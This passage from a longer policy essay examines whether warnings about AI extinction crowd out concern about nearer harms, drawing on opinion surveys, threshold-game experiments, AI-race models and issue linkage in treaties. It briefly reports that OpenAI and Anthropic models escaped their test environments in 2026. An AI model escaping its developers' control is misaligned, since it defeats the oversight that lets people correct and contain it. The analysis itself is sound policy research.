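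Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, but rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, since human extinction would presumably matter more than misinformation. Some participants may have used the scale to express general unease about AI rather than to compare outcomes.

Some readers have overstated the finding. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from it that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes's statement in the press notice, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is more careful and fits the data better. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

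### What the experiments leave open

Participants read five headlines once, whereas someone following the news in September 2026 saw similar warnings daily for weeks. Repetition could reduce concern about other harms or increase it. The control group read no headlines, so the experiment also doesn't measure what readers fail to learn when a newspaper runs a story about extinction in place of one about deepfakes.

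Participants can also rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas money and committee hours are limited. A closer test would ask people to divide a fixed sum, after reading the headlines, between, say, a group helping victims of deepfakes and a laboratory studying runaway AI. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, to sign a petition for responsible AI development and to say which AI policies they supported. But the main text of their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so its evidence concerns what people believe rather than what they would do.

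Officials may react differently from the public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, especially among Republicans, and most officials favoured policies on data privacy, AI-related unemployment and safety. ChatGPT was released between the surveys and the extinction statement came out during the second, so the rise can't be attributed to either alone. It is also much easier for officials to support several policies in a survey than to choose which to put on an agenda.

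### Worry and attention

Critics who fear that extinction warnings distract from nearer harms can draw on the "finite pool of worry", a psychological theory that Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. According to the theory, people have limited emotional resources, so when one worry grows, others shrink. Research on the 2008 recession seemed to support this, with economic trouble displacing concern about climate change.

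COVID-19 was a much bigger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The perceived seriousness of climate change didn't change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55 per cent chose climate change as the bigger future threat to the world, and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

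Attention to climate change, unlike worry about it, fell during the pandemic. Tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 per cent of British tweets with a location tag in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent over the following months. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggested that attention may be the finite resource.

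In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. They took this as support for Weber's original theory of a finite pool of worry. But people can tweet less about a problem without worrying less about it, so the result fits a finite pool of attention just as well. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change did fall during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for the theory mixed.

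Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, so their result is what we would expect from the COVID-19 research. The pandemic was arguably a harsher test of whether one worry displaces another, since it was killing people, whereas an AI takeover is hypothetical. If the pandemic barely reduced concern about the climate, a few headlines about AI extinction risk are unlikely to stop people worrying about their jobs. However, Evensen and colleagues think climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry after years of publicity. Deepfakes have been publicised for less time, so concern about them may be easier to displace.

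Beliefs about AI and jobs seem hard to shift. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told different groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the group told 2026 was not significantly more alarmed than those given later dates. If a warning about jobs doesn't change how people feel about jobs, it is less surprising that a warning about extinction doesn't either.

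Critics can still plausibly make the narrower argument that the public keeps worrying about nearer harms but hears less about them. Even that is uncertain, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, whereas an article about AI escaping human control may well mention jobs too.

### Which messages move people

Campaigners need people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they thought about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Counting these choices gives each message a score relative to the others.

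Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms explain people's responses to AI risk.

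The researchers all work for organisations with a stake in campaigning: the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They were arguing for a strategy as well as testing one. But they are worried about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to hope the message would fail.

The test measures how well each message mobilises people, not whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about nearer harms. One of the six themes had to come last, even if all of them move people, and extinction's low score doesn't show that hearing about it makes a message about jobs less appealing. If anything, a message that moves few people seems unlikely to draw many away from other causes. But the result is also a problem for the argument that fear of extinction helps cooperation, because a fear that doesn't get voters to sign petitions won't put much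 pressure on governments to negotiate.

People who report high concern in a survey may still not act on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose reversing the spillover argument by starting with nearer harms, such as the suicides of teenagers who had become attached to chatbots. They argue that public anger over such deaths makes AI matter more to voters, and lawmakers respond. The resulting rules might include safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risk. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually became a single environmental agenda.

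The step from anger to general rules is doubtful. A legislator responding quickly to a teenager's death can set an age limit for chatbots and stop there, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns may stall at such measures. Still, if anger over nearer harms does lead to general rules, the case for extinction framing is weaker even if that framing distracts nobody, because campaigners could get the same rules with a message that more people respond to.

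One message may be able to cover both current harms and future catastrophes. In July and August 2026 the messaging firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a story that appealed to all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups aren't an experiment, so this doesn't show that the reverse order would have failed.

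### Opinion since September 2026

The experiments all predate Coxon's resignation and the publicity that followed, and opinion had already moved by then. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71 per cent of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Three years of warnings about extinction may have slowed the growth of worry about jobs, but they had not stopped it.

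At the end of September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March. When people had to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

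In another poll that month, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This is consistent with the two concerns coexisting. But respondents could call everything important, so the question has the same weakness as the ratings in the Zurich experiments.

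The way a question is asked makes a large difference to the answers. In YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, 9 to 16 per cent of people in each country put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, while more than half chose nuclear war. People can express concern about a danger when a pollster mentions it and still rank it well below others. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that wording changed the numbers a good deal, but that more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one in every survey.

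Concern about extinction may also be becoming partisan. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. Labow, by contrast, found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritised human control and protecting workers. A campaign seeking support from both parties might therefore do better to talk about control than about extinction.

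Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. The rules varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international authority. People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, with similar margins for AI in workplaces, policing and war. This suggests that the public wants caution about AI in general, rather than about one danger at the expense of another.

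Respondents also preferred international rules to national ones overall, but by a much smaller margin. The preference was weaker for workplaces and policing than for war, and it was absent in the two countries that lead in AI: the United States, where respondents had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules.

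## Whether a shared fear of catastrophe makes states cooperate

The spillover argument works only if fear of an AI catastrophe changes what governments do, not just what voters tell pollsters. A government can want to avert a disaster and still leave the expense to others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, helps show when fear overcomes that temptation. Much of the relevant work is about climate change, where countries worry about crossing a threshold beyond which the damage becomes catastrophic.

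### The threshold game

In a simple model, ten states can each contribute up to 10 units of effort towards averting a catastrophe that would harm each of them as much as losing 20 units. They all know that averting it takes 50 units in total. If the other nine states give 5 each, the tenth does best to give 5 as well, because it gives up 5 to avoid losing 20. If the others give nothing, it does best to give nothing too, because even 10 units from one state would not avert the catastrophe. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Once the states agree to give 5 each, none of them gains by cheating, so they only need to trust each other to keep the agreement.

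Now suppose the states know only that the threshold for avoiding catastrophe is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 units. Each extra unit given then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This reduces the ten states' combined expected loss by 2 units, but the giver's own by only 0.2, a hundredth of 20. That is less than the 1 unit it gives up, so no state gives anything, whatever the others do. Each state then loses 20 units, though it would have lost only 10 if they had all given their full 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each player leaves all of them worse off.

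A bigger catastrophe can restore cooperation. If each state stood to lose more than 100, giving an extra unit would save it more than one unit, and every state would give all it could. This seems to favour extinction framing, since it is hard to think of a larger loss, but governments also consider how likely the danger is. If the loss is 1,000 and a government sees only a 5 per cent chance that the danger exists at all, an extra unit is worth 0.5 to that government, so it still gives nothing. Telling governments how terrible a catastrophe would be may therefore achieve little if they doubt that it could happen.

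### What players did in the laboratory

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, report an experiment on how people respond to a shared danger. Students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid in €120 by the end, its members kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game. Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

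At the lowest risk, paying nothing made sense, because a student who did so kept €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share kept only €20. At the highest risk, a student who paid nothing kept an average of only €4 if the group failed, yet half the groups still failed. The students knew the target exactly but could not talk to each other.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg let players make promises and varied how much the players knew. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, so the cheaper chips alone were not enough. Before buying, students proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

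In one version of the game, students knew both the threshold and the loss. In the others, a computerised spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both after the students had bought their chips. When students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups averted the catastrophe, and in both failures a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When they didn't know it, 16 of 20 groups made the catastrophe certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

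Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed about 167 chips on average, compared with about 150 in the other groups, but bought only about half as many. Anyone who judged the groups by their declarations would have expected the wrong ones to succeed. If governments behave similarly, a strongly worded statement about AI risk is poor evidence that they will pay to reduce it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation. According to their model, players can cooperate as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. That is €15 divided by €0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They tested this on 500 students in groups of ten:

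| Possible thresholds (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avert catastrophe | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | Catastrophe |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | At least a 30% chance of averting it |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | Catastrophe |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | Catastrophe |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | One group had a 7% chance of averting it |

Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the model predicted. The same formula implies that players who stood to lose €100 could have cooperated across a range of about 105 chips. But the experiment kept the loss at €15, so it didn't test whether a much worse catastrophe would sustain cooperation across a wider range.

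Cooperation holds up better when people play for longer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game like Milinski's. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of averting catastrophe on average, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. According to the researchers' model, each of these groups would have paid in about $11 if its members had cared only about their own winnings, but the actual figure was about $101.

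Halfway through the game, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. A range of $84–156 didn't help. With a range of $108–132, the probability of success was 61 per cent, up from 42 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference could be due to chance. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Fear of an uncertain catastrophe may therefore increase effort, but not enough to prevent the catastrophe.

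These players were mostly students risking small sums, and none gained from another's weakness. Governments have far more at stake and can gain from a rival's losses.

### When the catastrophe is a by-product of a race

With AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which people lose control of a system, or the amount of safety work needed to prevent this. Nobody knows where either threshold lies, and experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all. So AI looks more like the version of the game in which cooperation failed, except that the possible loss is much greater.

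AI also differs from the game in how states' efforts combine. In the game, the ten states' contributions add up, so one state can make up for another's failure to pay. With AI, one state that races ahead might cause a catastrophe alone, however careful the others are. But only a few states can build the most advanced systems, and two governments can watch each other more easily than ten can.

Recent models of an AI race differ on how much fear helps. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better by letting safety research catch up. At levels in between,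 both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the results support the idea that greater danger can produce restraint without a world government to enforce it. But both firms in the model know exactly how far safety research has advanced and what level of AI it can handle. Players in the laboratory stopped cooperating when they lacked that kind of knowledge. The firms can also see each other's progress. When firms in the model can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

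*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If states think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, pausing serves their own interests. But when the two states are nearly level, each is most tempted to cut corners and get ahead. In another possible outcome, the leader pauses out of caution while the weaker state races to overtake it.

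Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The seven argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Part of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which reflect the views of scientists and voters more than those of the officials who would have to agree to a pause. Roussel and colleagues also note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. That is below the lowest risk in Milinski's experiment, at which every group failed, although the students in it could lose at most €40.

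*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe would hurt every player, so it cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first, and making it worse deters nobody. For example, a government that expects its rival to build a dangerous machine regardless faces the danger whether or not it stops, but if it stops, it also loses the race. A more alarming warning about extinction gives that government no new reason to stop. It would need to believe that stopping would lower the risk, most obviously because its rival would stop too.

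*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to racing but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same view of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas). It assigns a value to each outcome and raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation might reduce the risk of war as well as of an AI disaster. With that change, restraint becomes a sensible strategy for a state that trusts its rival. The values are the authors' judgements, so they clarify the reasoning but don't show that governments see the outcomes the same way. Officials who fear a rival's AI more than AI itself would still want to build it first.

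### Steps that cost little

Some forms of cooperation don't require states to give up the race. A government could warn others when a dangerous system escapes its developers' control, or agree with them on whom to call. In the example with the unknown threshold, each unit a player gave saved that player 0.2 but cost 1. If a government could get the same saving at a cost of 0.1, it would do so even if nobody else did.

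Barrett and Dannenberg's results offer some support for this. In the 2012 experiment, 36 to 39 per cent of students who didn't know the threshold bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price. A cheap chip returned only half its price to the buyer, so these students were somewhat generous, but not enough to buy the expensive ones. Their purchases did little or nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

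That failure matters less for the spillover argument than for preventing extinction. If fear leads the United States and China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, officials could later use the contacts to discuss other harms, even if neither country slows down. Reports could also make capabilities less secret, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes restraint easier. But governments might not want to send them for the same reason, since a rival could learn from an honest account of an accident how advanced a system is. States are therefore more likely to take small steps when they can describe a danger without revealing how they built the system.

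### Whether states act only after a shock

Another view is that warnings rarely bring states together and disasters more often do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that competition has made binding agreement on AI close to impossible. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Less powerful countries worry more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. The researchers argue that better summits will not change these interests.

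A crisis might make states cooperate, because delay could become worse for them than agreement. Since governments have little time to negotiate once a crisis begins, Wilkinson and colleagues want them to prepare agreements beforehand. States would settle the core duties and enforcement procedures, but divide a draft into parts so that they could adopt the ones that fit the crisis. They would also agree on red lines, open private channels between officials, and give their AI safety institutes formal powers to respond. The researchers call this "second-best" to reaching agreement before anything goes wrong.

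Their most convincing example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to Basel III, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold, and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The crisis hit all the major economies at once, and experts understood how it spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act, and the new board grew out of an existing forum. But poorer countries, which the crisis had also hurt, had little influence over the rules.

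The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a much weaker example. Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to take charge. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify which targets states should not attack, but governments had begun to develop those norms at the United Nations by 2015. In their view, COVID-19 did far more damage than either of these crises and still produced few lasting arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

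Nuclear accidents show the same variation within a single technology. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident frightened people around the world, but very little radiation escaped and no other country suffered direct harm. The American nuclear industry created a body to inspect its plants, and foreign regulators improved their training, but governments signed no new treaty.

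A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and its fallout spread across Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Within five months, governments had negotiated two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, the agency's members adopted only a non-binding action plan.

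Even after Chernobyl, the commitments that states agreed to quickly were relatively modest. The two conventions of 1986 obliged states to share information and made it easier to send help, but they didn't require anyone to close a reactor. States didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. A shock involving AI might similarly produce an agreement on reporting accidents long before one on slowing development.

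States have also cooperated without a disaster to prompt them. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, though restraint in both places meant giving up fairly little at the time. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly caused a nuclear war. The following year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, together with Britain, agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear tests. Fear of what had nearly happened was evidently enough to produce some cooperation between enemies.

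The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in summer 2026 look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl, because they alarmed many people but did other countries no damage comparable to fallout. Pressure for restraint within the industry grew soon afterwards, and the escapes may have contributed to it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and other company leaders voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh recount that more than 1,300 computer scientists then asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, though this appeal was not itself an agreement between governments.

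A larger AI disaster might still divide states. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, but they might not be able to tell whether an AI system that shut down a power grid had malfunctioned, followed a criminal's instructions or acted for a hostile government. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about which had happened, each could use the disaster as a reason to compete harder over AI.

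Wilkinson and colleagues expect states to cooperate most readily over an AI crisis if its harm is undeniable, affects the major powers equally, and falls in an area such as finance where experts have authority and institutions exist. AI failures that froze the world's markets would fit this description better than a dispute over whether a model was beginning to escape human control. Governments could prepare for such failures without first agreeing on whether AI threatens extinction. But the same approach offers little help to workers whose jobs disappear gradually, because their losses may never look like a crisis at any one time.

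## How linking issues can help or wreck an agreement

Governments could protect workers through an agreement made for another reason, even without a crisis to bring them together. For example, a country that badly wanted a treaty on runaway AI might accept rules on automation or deepfakes to get it. This is called issue linkage, and the second premise of the spillover argument, that cooperation over catastrophe carries over to other issues, depends heavily on it. Economists and political scientists have studied linkage since the 1970s, mostly in trade, military alliances and climate talks. They have found that it can make agreements possible, but can also prevent ones that would otherwise have succeeded.

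### Links for leverage and links of substance

The basic distinction, between tactical and substantive linkage, comes from Ernst Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980). In tactical linkage, negotiators tie unrelated issues together only to gain bargaining power. In substantive linkage, they tie issues together because they believe the issues share causes or remedies. Haas emphasised that governments change their minds about which issues belong to a problem as they learn more about it and their aims change.

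Richard Nixon's dealings with Japan are a clear case of tactical linkage. From 1969 to 1972, his administration wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States, and it succeeded by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied, to Japan, as Musgrave (2010) recounts in *Entangling Alliances*. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles posed a comparable threat, but he refused to link trade with security in those cases. Musgrave concludes that a leader's power to resist a link may matter more than the power to force one. A government that doesn't want to discuss workers' rights could presumably keep them out of talks on AI catastrophe by refusing to link the issues.

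Haas doubted that a package would work if its parts had too little in common. He called the law of the sea negotiations "premature" packaging because the issues were so varied and connected only by the ocean. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes this passage, calls it "really wrong". The outcome partly supports both views. Negotiators finished a convention in 1982 and most states have since joined it, but the United States has stayed out, originally because it objected to the rules on seabed mining.

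AI could be a similarly loose category. A deepfake, a hiring program and a system that escapes its developers' control all involve software, but the same remedy may not work for all of them. A government that links them without knowing whether they share a remedy is relying on bargaining power, even if it gives another reason for the link.

### Trades that help both sides

Governments can link issues at different stages. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) describes three types of linkage distinguished by the economist Giovanni Maggi (2016). Negotiation linkage means settling several issues in a single bargain. Enforcement linkage means punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. Participation linkage means using the benefits of one agreement to get countries to join another.

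Negotiation linkage can benefit everyone. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known links of their day were attempts by countries to extend their power from one area to another. But they argued that governments could also use links to trade concessions, much as people trade goods. Suppose agreement A would make states X and Y share safety tests of their most advanced AI models, and agreement B would make companies in both states label AI-made videos. X worries more about catastrophe and Y about misinformation. With invented numbers, their gains and losses might look like this:

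| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement A (safety tests) | +5 | −1 |
| Agreement B (labels) | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

Y would reject A on its own, and X would reject B. If they negotiate both together, each gains 3. X could instead pay Y to accept A, but Conconi notes that governments rarely use cash payments this way.

The trade works because the two states want different things. Jepsen (2011), in *Fra konflikt til kompromis* ("From conflict to compromise"), gives two requirements for such a trade. The parties must take opposing positions on the issues, so each has something to concede. They must also rank the issues differently, so each can give up what it values less.

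This is a problem for the spillover argument, which starts from a fear that states share. If X and Y each gained 5 from sharing safety tests and each lost 1 from labelling videos, they would agree to share tests and leave out labelling. Their shared fear of catastrophe would give them no reason to add anything else. The nearer harm would be included only if at least one state whose help the others need cared about it more than they do.

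### How an extra issue can sink a deal

Suppose X and Y are ready to sign A and B, which together would benefit each of them by 3. X then asks for a third agreement, C, which would benefit X by 6 and harm Y by 4. The package would give X 9 but leave Y worse off by 1, so Y would refuse to sign, even though the combined gain has risen from 6 to 8. The two states could drop C, or X could offer Y something else. But if X insists on C and Y still refuses, they lose A and B as well.

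Critics of linkage call it hostage-taking when a state deliberately blocks an agreement that others need until they give way on something else. This is especially easy where every party has a veto, as each of the 194 parties did under the consensus rule in the UN climate talks that Jepsen analysed in *Klimaforhandlinger, hårdknuder og koblinger med andre emner*. *To Link or Not to Link?*, a study of bargaining strategies in climate talks, describes how states also add and drop issues during negotiations to shift the outcome in their favour.

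Jepsen's 2011 article concludes from this that linking issues is relatively safe when none of them has much chance alone, because there is little to lose. Linking is risky when one issue could have passed by itself, because a deadlock over another can now block it. If the United States and China could easily agree on a channel for reporting AI accidents, tying it to a dispute over automation would endanger that agreement.

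Linking issues also makes an agreement slower to negotiate and harder to write. Conconi cites research suggesting that linkage is fairly uncommon because bargaining gets slower and more expensive as issues and countries are added. This may be why governments link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in global ones. Maggi noted that when an agreement covers several issues, it is harder to specify what each party must do and to check whether it has done it. Delay would be a particular problem for an AI agreement, since the systems it covered could be out of date by the time governments signed it.

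### Getting countries to join

Participation linkage deals with the temptation to let other countries do the work of preventing a catastrophe. Trade agreements suffer less from this problem because members can deny outsiders the benefits. Some economists have therefore proposed offering trade benefits only to countries that also help with a shared problem. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The European Union gives extra tariff cuts to vulnerable poorer countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring of their compliance.

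For AI, the benefit could be access to advanced chips or models. Less powerful countries that want this access might accept safety rules in return. A government that controlled access could also ask for worker protections.

Requiring countries to settle issues together can backfire, however. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2001) distinguish between letting countries link issues and forbidding them to sign agreements on a single issue, which they call a tie-in. They model countries that trade with each other and suffer from each other's pollution. A tie-in is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade, and when countries could otherwise benefit from a partial environmental agreement without joining it. It can do damage when environmental rules are expensive and countries gain little from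 a partial agreement they haven't joined, because a country that would have joined a trade agreement may then prefer to join nothing.

For AI, a helpful link would attach an easy-to-meet rule, such as a common format for labels, to something countries badly want. But adding a burdensome rule on dismissing workers to a safety agreement could drive some countries away from it.

Linking issues can also harm countries outside the agreement. Conconi describes a model by Nuno Limão in which a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The large country then has a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because this makes the special treatment more valuable and lets it ask for more in return. A government that traded chips for safety commitments would have the same reason to tighten its export controls on countries outside the deal.

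Countries may also disagree about the order of negotiations. In a model by Brian Copeland, which Conconi also describes, countries that export highly polluting goods want to secure free trade before discussing the environment, because they can then bargain harder over it. Importers want to discuss both together. Similarly, a country that had already secured its supply of chips would have less reason to make concessions on safety or labour.

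### Using one agreement to enforce another

No court can force a state to keep its promises, so an agreement lasts only while each member prefers keeping it to breaking it. Enforcement linkage gives members more to lose by breaking it. For example, Ecuador won permission from the World Trade Organization (WTO) to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union, in retaliation for the EU's policy on bananas (Limão, 2002, *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*).

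A simple calculation shows when such threats work. Suppose two governments agree to report serious AI accidents to each other. While both comply, each gains 5 a year. A government that hides an accident gains 2 once, but the other then stops reporting for good. Let d be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. The year after next has a weight of d × d, and so on, and the weights of all future years add up to d/(1−d). The agreement holds if:

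d/(1−d) × yearly gain from cooperation ≥ one-off gain from cheating

Now suppose they also agree to make companies label images, sound and video made with AI. Each government gains only 2 a year from this, and cheating brings a one-off gain of 4, perhaps because unlabelled videos are useful for influencing a rival's election. They can keep the two agreements separate or pool them strictly, so that any breach ends both. Under strict pooling, a government that is going to cheat on one agreement has no reason to keep the other. It compares a yearly gain of 7 from keeping both with a one-off gain of 6 from breaking both.

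| Weight on next year (d) | d/(1−d) | Accident reporting alone | Labelling alone | Strictly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 against 2: holds | 3 against 4: fails | 10.5 against 6: holds |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 against 2: holds | 1.3 against 4: fails | 4.7 against 6: fails |

When d is 0.6, pooling saves the labelling agreement. The threat of losing accident reports is more than enough to stop governments hiding accidents, and the excess also deters them from cheating on labels. When d is 0.4, the excess is too small to deter that cheating, so pooling makes accident reporting fail too, although it would have survived alone.

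With these numbers, pooling helps only if d is between about 0.46 and 0.67. Above that range, both agreements hold without pooling. Between about 0.29 and 0.46, pooling wrecks accident reporting, and below 0.29 neither agreement holds. So governments can safely use one agreement to enforce the other only if they value the future quite highly. A government that expects to win the AI race within a few years may not value it enough, since it might not need its rival's cooperation after that. Warnings that superintelligence is imminent could therefore make linked agreements harder to sustain, even if they make governments more willing to sign them.

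Governments could also pool the issues under a less strict rule. Suppose d is 0.4 and they agree to label only half as much material, which halves both the yearly gain and the one-off gain from cheating. Two-thirds of the yearly gain of 6 is 4, which equals the one-off gain, so the pooled agreement would just hold. A pooled agreement can therefore hold with a modest rule on a nearer harm even if an ambitious rule would make the whole agreement fail.

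### Where the extra deterrence would come from

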